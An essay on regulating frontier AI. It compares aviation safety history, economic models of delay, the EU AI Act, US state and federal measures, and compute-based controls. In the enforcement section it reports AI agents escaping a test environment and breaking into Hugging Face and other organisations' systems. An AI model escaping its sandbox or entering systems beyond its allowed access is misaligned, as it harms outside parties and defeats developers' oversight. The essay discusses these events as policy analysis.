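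The Comet, a British aircraft and the first jet airliner, shows the importance of finding the cause of an accident. One broke up over the Mediterranean in January 1954. The airline stopped flying the type, and engineers modified it against every cause they could think of. Flights resumed on 23 March, and on 8 April another Comet broke up, killing all 21 people aboard. Investigators then put a complete fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside it to simulate thousands of flights, until the metal cracked from fatigue. As with leaded petrol in 1926, people had ended a pause before they had the evidence they needed, though with the Comet they discovered the mistake in two weeks.

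International rules spread such findings. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries recognise each other's certificates if these meet minimum standards, now set by the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft take part. The investigation's stated purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The agency cannot punish a government, but the United States or the European Union may restrict the airlines of a country that neglects the standards.

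American airlines had 24 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles they flew. At that rate they would have several thousand a year today. According to Boeing, the fatal accident rate for jet airliners in the United States fell from about 40 per million departures in 1959 to fewer than two within ten years, and has been about 0.1 in recent years.

| Period | Passenger boardings for each death |
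|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

Flying became about 39 times safer in half a century, long after airlines were a mature industry. Regulation doesn't explain all of this improvement, since jet engines, weather radar and flight simulators also helped, and airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes. Having good data also doesn't guarantee that regulators will act on it. After an army helicopter hit an airliner near a Washington airport in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near that airport more than 15,000 times in about three years.

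### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to make checks on its behalf. From 2009 Boeing chose and managed the employees who did this at its own plants.

The 737 MAX updated a design that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Airlines had thousands of pilots trained on earlier 737s and wanted to avoid sending them to a simulator. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if simulator training was needed. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing later made the software much more powerful, and key FAA specialists did not learn of the change. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing also persuaded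 the FAA to let it omit MCAS from the pilots' manual.

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. FAA staff then estimated that without a fix the model might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Another MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. China grounded the plane the next day and European regulators followed. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, after most of the world had done so. The MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months, and in 2020 Congress tightened the rules on delegating checks to manufacturers.

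Entrenchment contributed to this failure. The airlines' investment in trained pilots gave Boeing a reason to hide a change, and the FAA's long reliance on Boeing's engineers made the change easier to hide. The system recovered partly because other countries could judge the aircraft for themselves and partly because the flight recorders survived both crashes. A company might have hidden a fault with slower effects for much longer.

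### Why crashes are good teachers

Regulators can learn from air crashes because crashes are visible and local, and society survives them. Many other harms lack these features. People hear of a crash within hours and investigators can recover the wreckage, whereas the harm from leaded petrol was invisible for decades. Most of the people a crash kills are on board, unlike the harm from CFCs, which was global. After a crash there are still investigators, factories and courts to put things right.

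Aviation's record supports this explanation. Small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel, and the US Environmental Protection Agency did not formally find that their lead emissions endanger public health until October 2023, 27 years after the country banned leaded fuel for road vehicles. American authorities have been far slower to deal with this harm than with a cracked wing.

Some AI failures resemble aircraft crashes. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, people will know, and engineers can examine the software. Hanson's objection is persuasive for such failures. It is much weaker for a system that helps someone start a pandemic or escapes its developer's control, because the first serious failure could be too large to learn from.

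### Why Anthropic chose the FAA as its model

On 10 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a plan for regulating the most capable models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the FAA as the template. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* cites the Collingridge dilemma and explains why the company had not asked for such rules earlier. He thought a law written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have imposed pointless requirements and missed the main risks. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy, where minor requirements could take up 95 percent of the effort while some of the largest risks were left out. The company therefore supported laws that only required developers to disclose their tests and safety procedures, as a way to gather evidence for stricter rules.

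Amodei believes the evidence has now arrived, chiefly from Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, which showed that AI poses real risks to cybersecurity. Anthropic's announcement, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls transparency alone "no longer sufficient". Amodei compares AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if designed or operated badly. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wants binding rules. The most capable models would have to pass tests by a qualified third party, and the government could block or reverse the release of a dangerous one.

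Anthropic's detailed proposal (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It addresses biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and regularly engage an outside evaluator. An agency would review the criteria for coverage at least once a year.

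The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls this an FAA-style testing regime, but the written plan is weaker than the comparison suggests. An airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers, while Anthropic's plan would not require one for each new model. The agency would act after finding a violation, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator or an assessment that a deployed model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then fine the developer, forbid it to release further models or, in extreme cases, restrict existing ones. One optional safeguard would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk, so an agency in the FAA's position after the first MAX crash could not have grounded the plane based on its staff's forecast.

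AI regulators would also depend on the firms they oversee, at least at first. Anthropic concedes that there is not yet a mature group of independent evaluators. It suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, and a common industry fund could pay them. These measures would address the conflict of interest better than the FAA's arrangement with Boeing did, but they would not create expertise outside the companies, and building that expertise may take years.

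Amodei partly accepts the reply that AI disasters may not resemble crashes. In June he wrote that the most powerful systems may soon look less like aircraft and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", and that governments might then need more aggressive measures, though he did not want to go further than the evidence supported. That restraint is hard to reconcile with his own account of speed, in which AI can go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses in the years Congress takes to pass a law. If he is right about that, legislators would have to write the stricter law well before anyone needed it. By September he was also calling for the industry to slow down.

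### The economics of waiting

Economists treat the choice between using a technology now and waiting as a question about the value of information. Suppose that using a technology now earns 10. There is an 80 percent chance that it is harmless and earns another 50 later, and a 20 percent chance that it is harmful, in which case continued use causes 100 in damage.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
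| Use it now | 10 + 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 | 30 |
| Wait, and find out whether it is harmful before using it | 0.8 × 50 | 40 |
| Wait, find out nothing, then use it | 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 | 20 |
| Use it now, if people can undo the harm for 20 | 10 + 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 20 | 46 |

If the harm is permanent, waiting is the best choice when people use the time to learn. A pause without research is the worst choice, because it only gives up the early earnings. If people can undo the harm for less than 50, using the technology now is better than waiting, even if the wait would reveal the truth.

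Waiting can be worthwhile even if the tests are imperfect. If they would detect a real harm half the time, waiting is worth 30, the same as using the technology now, and with better tests it is worth more. If the harm is larger, the tests must be better. If the damage were 1,000, using the technology now would be worth −150, and using it later would be worthwhile only if tests could detect the harm more than 80 percent of the time. With weaker tests, society would do best never to use it.

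In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans models how a regulator learns whether AI is harmful. The regulator chooses how widely to allow AI in each of two periods. Full use brings a benefit b in each period and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. The regulator believes that AI is harmful with probability μ, and values the second period at a fraction δ of the first. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses AI, from zero under a ban to certainty under full use.

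A regulator who could never learn anything would allow AI only if μ was below b/d. If use is reversible, a regulator who learns from use will accept an expected loss at first in return for the information, and will allow full use as long as

μ ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

(The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoffs give a plus.) With b = 10, d = 40 and δ = 0.9, the limit rises from 25 percent to about 39 percent. If use is irreversible, the regulator should allow full use immediately only when μ is below b / ((1 + δ)d − δb), which is about 15 percent. Just above that level, it should allow some use and observe the results.

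Gans then supposes that a laboratory can detect harm without anyone using AI, as in drug testing. Learning is then no longer a reason to hurry, and it can be a reason to delay if use is irreversible. He doubts that laboratories can detect harms that depend on how people respond, such as students losing motivation once AI can do their assignments. He also worries that by the time harm appears, the leading type of AI may have advanced so far that switching to a safer type is difficult or impossible. Like Collingridge, he recommends keeping alternatives available, which he would do by funding research on neglected designs.

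Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of MIT had reached a more cautious result in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). They found that society should adopt a risky new technology slowly at first, then faster as it learns. As Gans points out, in their model society learns about the danger over time whether or not anyone uses the technology, and users may be unable to go back. Faster growth in the technology can also be a reason to adopt it more slowly. The published version (2024) specifies that this holds if the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. A likely explanation is that most of the gains from a fast-improving technology lie in the future, so society gives up relatively little by waiting, while a disaster would be larger. Without regulation, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they do not bear all of the damage. According to Quartz's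 *The economic case for slowing down AI*, a tax on machine learning combined with limits on its use in particular industries might work best.

In both models, society carries on after the damage, as it does after an air crash. If harm in Gans's first period could prevent the second, discovering the harm would be worth nothing. Gans also treats the 2023 open letter as a call to pause the adoption of AI, although the letter called for a pause only in training. People would keep learning from the systems already in use during such a pause, so his argument for learning by doing is much weaker against it than against Heinberg's ban.

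Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that in many situations, holding companies liable for harm afterwards works better than restricting them beforehand. Liability suits air crashes, since investigators can usually find the cause and insurers can pay the families. But it would do little to deter a company from risking a disaster that cost more than the company was worth.

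### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world on the scale of electricity or the internet, and about as slowly. They distinguish what AI can do in a laboratory from what people use it for. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and banks to adopt AI slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give regulators time to learn from early failures.

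They reject the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence and expect companies to control AI with familiar methods, such as monitoring, automatic shut-offs and limits on what a system can access. They argue that nobody will give a system important powers until it has proved reliable in less important work. They favour resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover, and oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands because they think this would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

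If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread slowly, it will also become entrenched slowly, and governments will have longer to act than Heinberg feared. But the delays they describe occur in organisations with established ways of working and strong reasons for caution. AI companies adopt their own products much faster, and Amodei writes that models already produce most of the code at the major ones. A criminal who wants to use AI to attack a power grid also doesn't have to wait for hospitals to adopt it. Resilience is good protection against failures that leave most of society working, as a plane crash does. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the people who want a ban about whether AI can cause a larger failure, and the history of electricity can't settle that question.

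### Triggers and early commitments

A legislature can also decide on its response in advance and leave the timing open, which lawyers call adaptive regulation. A law might expire unless legislators renew it, let an agency adjust a threshold, or impose stricter duties once some measurement passes a set level. Existing AI laws include some of these provisions. Anthropic's plan for job losses, published alongside its safety proposals, is a clear example of a response set in advance. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the plan's three levels of support for workers, which would begin when unemployment reached about 5 percent, about 10 percent, and a level higher than any in the past.

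Such triggers reduce Hanson's problem, because legislators do not have to predict when a harm will arrive, and they reduce delay, because the response is already law. But they need something officials can measure. Governments publish unemployment figures every month and have time to react to them, but nobody publishes a similar figure for how close a model is to escaping control. If lawmakers used deaths as the trigger, the law would work for accidents on the scale of an air crash, but would respond to a pandemic only after it had begun.

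Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, has proposed what he calls if-then commitments, which are triggered by what a model can do. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to delay the model until it could reliably stop users from getting that help. He wants companies to make such commitments before they know the details and revise them as they learn, so that governments have something tested to write into law.

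He explained the urgency in *We're Not Ready* in October 2023. He put the risk that AI able to transform the world would arrive within a few years at more than 10 percent. Protecting such AI from thieves could take years, and making it safe could require scientific breakthroughs that nobody could schedule, so even decades of preparation might not be enough. If the decision had been his alone, he would have paused AI development worldwide immediately, but he was less sure that a partial pause would help. He saw commitments as a compromise that people who expected the danger much later could also accept.

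Karnofsky's proposal is the best answer to the objection that AI disasters may not be visible, local or survivable, because a test can trigger the response before anyone is hurt. The proposal depends on the quality of the tests, and the invented example shows how good they would have to be when the possible damage is very large. It also depends on who can revise the commitment. A developer can weaken a voluntary promise just as a model approaches the trigger, whereas an airline can't amend an airworthiness directive to avoid expensive repairs.

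## The EU AI Act and American AI laws

### How the EU came to regulate general-purpose models

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by use. It would ban a few uses and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. KSG India's *EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* counts one use of the word "chatbot" in the proposal's 108 pages.

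The member states' governments, meeting as the Council of the EU, agreed on their version of the AI Act on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*, they added a section on AI systems with many purposes but left the Commission to work out the duties later. In Table.Media's *AI rapporteur* (2023), Dragoș Tudorache, who was leading the European Parliament's work on the Act, said that the Council had thought it too early in the autumn of 2022 to regulate models like ChatGPT, and that by May 2023 several governments had probably changed their minds.

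Parliament's negotiators first tried to fit the new models into the existing categories. *Artificial intelligence*, an early 2023 note from the law firm Bird & Bird, describes the negotiators' proposal to classify any system that writes complex text without human oversight as high-risk. That could have put a tool for drafting short stories under the same rules as software that rejects job applicants. The final law instead has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which Parliament and the Council agreed on in December 2023. A year of argument produced a better rule than the first attempt, as Robin Hanson would have expected.

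The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of it did not apply immediately. The chapter on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. Every provider must now document its models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of the most capable models must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. *Article 113* delayed the power to fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 do not have to comply until August 2027.

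### The computing threshold

The extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes a model has the capabilities that create such risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, roughly the amount used for GPT-4. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros.

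A model above the threshold is only presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its provider can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not create such a risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, a rule that it writes itself and that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. Two years after the Act entered into force, the threshold was still 10<sup>25</sup>.

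This is much more flexible than a fixed number in a statute, but it leaves open whether the number should rise or fall. The Commission wrote in 2024 that updates should keep the threshold on the most advanced models, which would mean raising it as training runs grow. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, as Aguirre admitted about his own proposed cap. If the Commission raised the threshold to follow the leading companies, a model that counted as risky in 2025 might be exempt from the extra duties in 2028, even though it would be no safer and far more people could afford to build one.

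### The Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament and the Council adopted the change in June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as lifts and toys. The duties on general-purpose models did not change, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) points out.

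The main official reason was that the rules were not ready to use. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the delay in writing the technical standards that were supposed to explain to companies how to comply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists other missed deadlines. The Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models ten weeks late. Member states had to name their supervisors by August 2025, but a year later only five had completed notification of the office serving as their single point of contact. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds the motive of making Europe more competitive by reducing the burden on business.

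Campaign groups wanted Parliament and the Council to reject the deal. Amnesty International's *EU* (2026), a joint appeal with several other organisations, argued that it rewarded industry lobbying and reopened hard-won protections. ECNL's *AI Omnibus*, from a non-profit that works on civil society law, objected that the Commission had not properly assessed the effects, and predicted that companies would rush systems to market before the rules applied. Companies have a reason to do so because, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a high-risk system already on sale before the fixed dates has to comply only if its maker later changes the design significantly.

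Late standards are a good reason to postpone the duties that depend on them, but they don't explain why the Omnibus also reduces the information that providers must put in a public database. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* criticises this change because it makes mistakes in classifying systems harder to find. The competitiveness motive explains the change better. The Omnibus is therefore evidence of both slow rule-making and industry pressure, though the industry sought changes to a part of the law that had never taken effect.

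The Commission originally proposed a trigger like those in theories of adaptive regulation. The high-risk rules would have applied six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that the standards were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates make it easier for companies to plan, but if the standards are late again, legislators will have to either postpone the rules again or let them apply without standards that show companies how to comply.

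The Omnibus also bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or that generate child sexual abuse material. It is the fastest rule in this history, applying from 2 December 2026, little more than a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus. Fines run up to 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission was still consulting on guidelines for the ban when it took effect. The harm was easy to see and had identifiable victims, as an air crash does, and almost nobody was willing to defend it.

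### State laws in America

In the United States, most binding rules for the largest models come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. Illinois's SB 315 is also aimed at the most capable models.

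None of these measures requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. Two earlier bills came closer to that. California's SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The New York legislature passed a similar prohibition in the original RAISE Act in 2025, but the version Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign did not include it.

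SB 53 gives voluntary promises some legal force. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published plan, so a promise in the plan to delay a dangerous model becomes enforceable. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as a large developer. The developer may also rewrite the plan if it publishes the change and its reasons. This is better than a promise with no penalty, but it would not stop a company that wanted to abandon its promise.

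State legislatures have acted quickly on AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an industry count of 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, of which 131 became law. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, but in May 2026, before the law took effect, the state replaced it with one based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado's rules, like the EU's high-risk rules, were weakened before anyone could see whether they worked.

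### The White House accord and the fight over preemption

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

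The federal government has put more effort into preempting state AI laws (overriding them with federal law) than into writing its own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these executive measures is a statute. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state law.

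Political pressure has sometimes stopped state AI bills without a statute to block them. In February 2026 the White House told legislators in Utah, a Republican state, that a Republican's bill on frontier models was "unfixable". According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate. Pressure failed in Connecticut, where the governor signed a broad AI bill that a technology trade group had asked him to veto.

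Congress has tried to combine preemption with federal rules. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which covers developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. It would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would preserve any state law stricter than the federal one. It would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

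The bill was still pending in early December, but all unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The same is true of the Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligence. The AI measures with the best chance of passing before then were limits on selling advanced chips to China, which members of both parties wanted to attach to the annual defence bill.

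The table compares what each measure would let officials do.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | What it mainly requires | Can officials stop a release? | Can officials stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force, with fines since August | Risk assessment, risk reduction, incident reports | Yes, within the EU | No express power |
| California SB 53 | In force | A published safety plan, incident reports | No | No |
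| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | No | No |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Internal controls and an outside auditor | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, being rewritten | Transparency, audits, incident reports | Not settled | Not settled |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Bill | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | Yes | Yes |

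Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would remove the model from the European market, but the developer could keep using it in California, including to build its successor. None of the laws in force lets a government order a developer to stop training. Amodei asked Congress on 30 November to authorize the US government to halt development of a dangerous model.

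### Legal time and technical time

The research group METR has the most widely used measure of how fast AI systems are improving. It gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. In 2025 METR found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

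A little over 63 months passed between the Commission's proposal and the start of its power to fine model providers. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it doubles nine times in that period and grows about 500-fold. METR's January 2026 update found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, and later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Anthropic were about four months. These faster rates apply only to recent years, so the table uses them from the start of 2024.

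| Assumed doubling time | Doublings from April 2021 to August 2026 | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months throughout | 9 | About 500 times |
| 7 months until the end of 2023, then 4 months | 12 | About 5,000 times |
| 7 months until the end of 2023, then 89 days | 15 | About 40,000 times |

The spread shows how sensitive the answer is to the rate. METR's measurements of particular models are firmer. METR put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated three years later, at 16 hours or more. That is at least eight doublings in 36 months, whereas doubling every seven months would have produced five.

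Individual delays look long when measured in doublings. At four months per doubling, the Omnibus postponed the main high-risk rules by four doublings, and a three-year freeze on state laws would last for nine. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Doug Fiefia, who wrote the failed Utah bill, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

A time horizon is a poor measure of risk. A model that could do a month of bookkeeping would have a long horizon and be fairly harmless, while one that gave a terrorist a crucial ten-minute answer would not need a long horizon. METR counts a task as within reach if the model succeeds half the time, which is too unreliable for many jobs but good enough for an attacker who can keep trying. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. And a 500-fold rise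 in the horizon does not make a law 500 times more out of date, since a law against fraud, for example, still works when criminals buy faster computers.

### Duties and powers in place of technical detail

The fraud example suggests how legislatures might regulate a technology that changes faster than they can pass laws. They can require developers to assess and reduce serious risks, give an agency the power to intervene, and leave the technical details to documents that officials can revise quickly. The EU's chapter on general-purpose models largely works this way. Negotiators finished the chapter when GPT-4 was among the best models in the world, and the first serious case under it involved something GPT-4 could not have done.

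In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. The Act already required risk assessments and incident reports, so the Commission could ask what had gone wrong without a new law.

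The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Regnier also said, wrongly, that the Act was "fully enforced"; the main high-risk rules were still 15 months away.

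The process then slowed down. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the breaches in October, about three months after OpenAI's disclosure. It received their answers on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* (4 December) reports that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. As of 4 December, it had not fined anyone or requested that any model be withdrawn. By comparison, most of the world's aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within three days of its second crash.

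Staffing is part of the problem. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A broadly worded duty also takes more expertise to enforce than a precise one, because somebody has to judge whether a company's risk assessment was good enough. Leaving out the detail saves the legislature time, but the agency then has to work it out case by case.

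The Act's scope is harder to fix. It excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market, and the agents were under test when they escaped. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers therefore dispute whether the Act applies to the breaches. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* adds that the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The Commission could also argue that the companies failed in their duty to assess risks from developing their models. A court may have to decide, which could take years.

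David Janků's *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the Centre for Future Generations, had warned about this gap. It argued that once a company has trained a dangerous model, the model can be stolen or get out by accident even if the company never releases it. Janků wanted governments to define which systems are too risky to build and to require evidence of safety before training starts. The July breaches support his point about timing, though the damage was limited and the companies involved were able to report it. But his proposal would bring back the information problem in a severe form, because a regulator would have to judge a model that nobody had built or tested.

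Four months is too short to call the enforcement a failure, since investigations of large companies often take years. On the evidence so far, the general duties have stayed relevant as the models changed, which is a success for this way of writing laws. However, officials act slowly and can do little before a release. These weaknesses matter more for a system that might escape while its developer is still testing it than for harms that build up gradually in hiring or policing.

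## Whether AI is becoming harder to control

No law in force lets a government stop a training run, so a government that wants that power will have to create it later, when AI may be harder to control. Trends such as cheaper training, the copying of models and growing investment are making control harder. Other trends may make it easier, but they are not moving at the same speed.

### Chips as a chokepoint

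Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, based a draft treaty on this fact. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the advanced processors inside them, mostly by a process that probably only two or three plants can run. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. A government could therefore track new chips by watching a small number of factories.

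Large data centres are also hard to hide because of their size and power use. Scher and colleagues measure that size in H100s, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. They think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. The table applies those judgements to three sizes of training run, using their assumption that each chip works at half its top speed.

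| Training compute | H100s needed to finish in 100 days | Prospect of finding the site |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | About 58,000 | Good |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | About 1,200 | Unclear |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | About 120 | Probably poor |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025. Governments could therefore find the sites that train the largest models, but might miss one that trained a model on the scale of GPT-4.

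Controlling AI through the supply of chips has two weaknesses. China is building its own chip industry, and if it catches up, control of TSMC and ASML will matter less. Chips are also harder to inspect than uranium plants. A chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has answered customers' questions, whereas a particle of dust can show how far a plant has enriched uranium. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

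### How better algorithms erode a limit

A limit on training compute works only while dangerous models need more than the limit allows. Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor g each year, a model that needs C today will fall below a limit L after this many years:

years = ln(C / L) / ln g

If a model needs 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the threshold is the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, C / L is 50, and ln 50 is about 3.9.

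| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Years until the model falls below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.6 |
| 6 times | 2.2 |
| 16 times | 1.4 |

The threefold figure, which Scher and colleagues use, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024). That paper covers models from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the compute needed halves about every eight months (95 percent confidence interval: 5 to 14 months). Across that interval, the answer in the first row ranges from 2.4 to 6.6 years. The sixfold figure is roughly the estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts results from many tests on a single scale. The paper describes its estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

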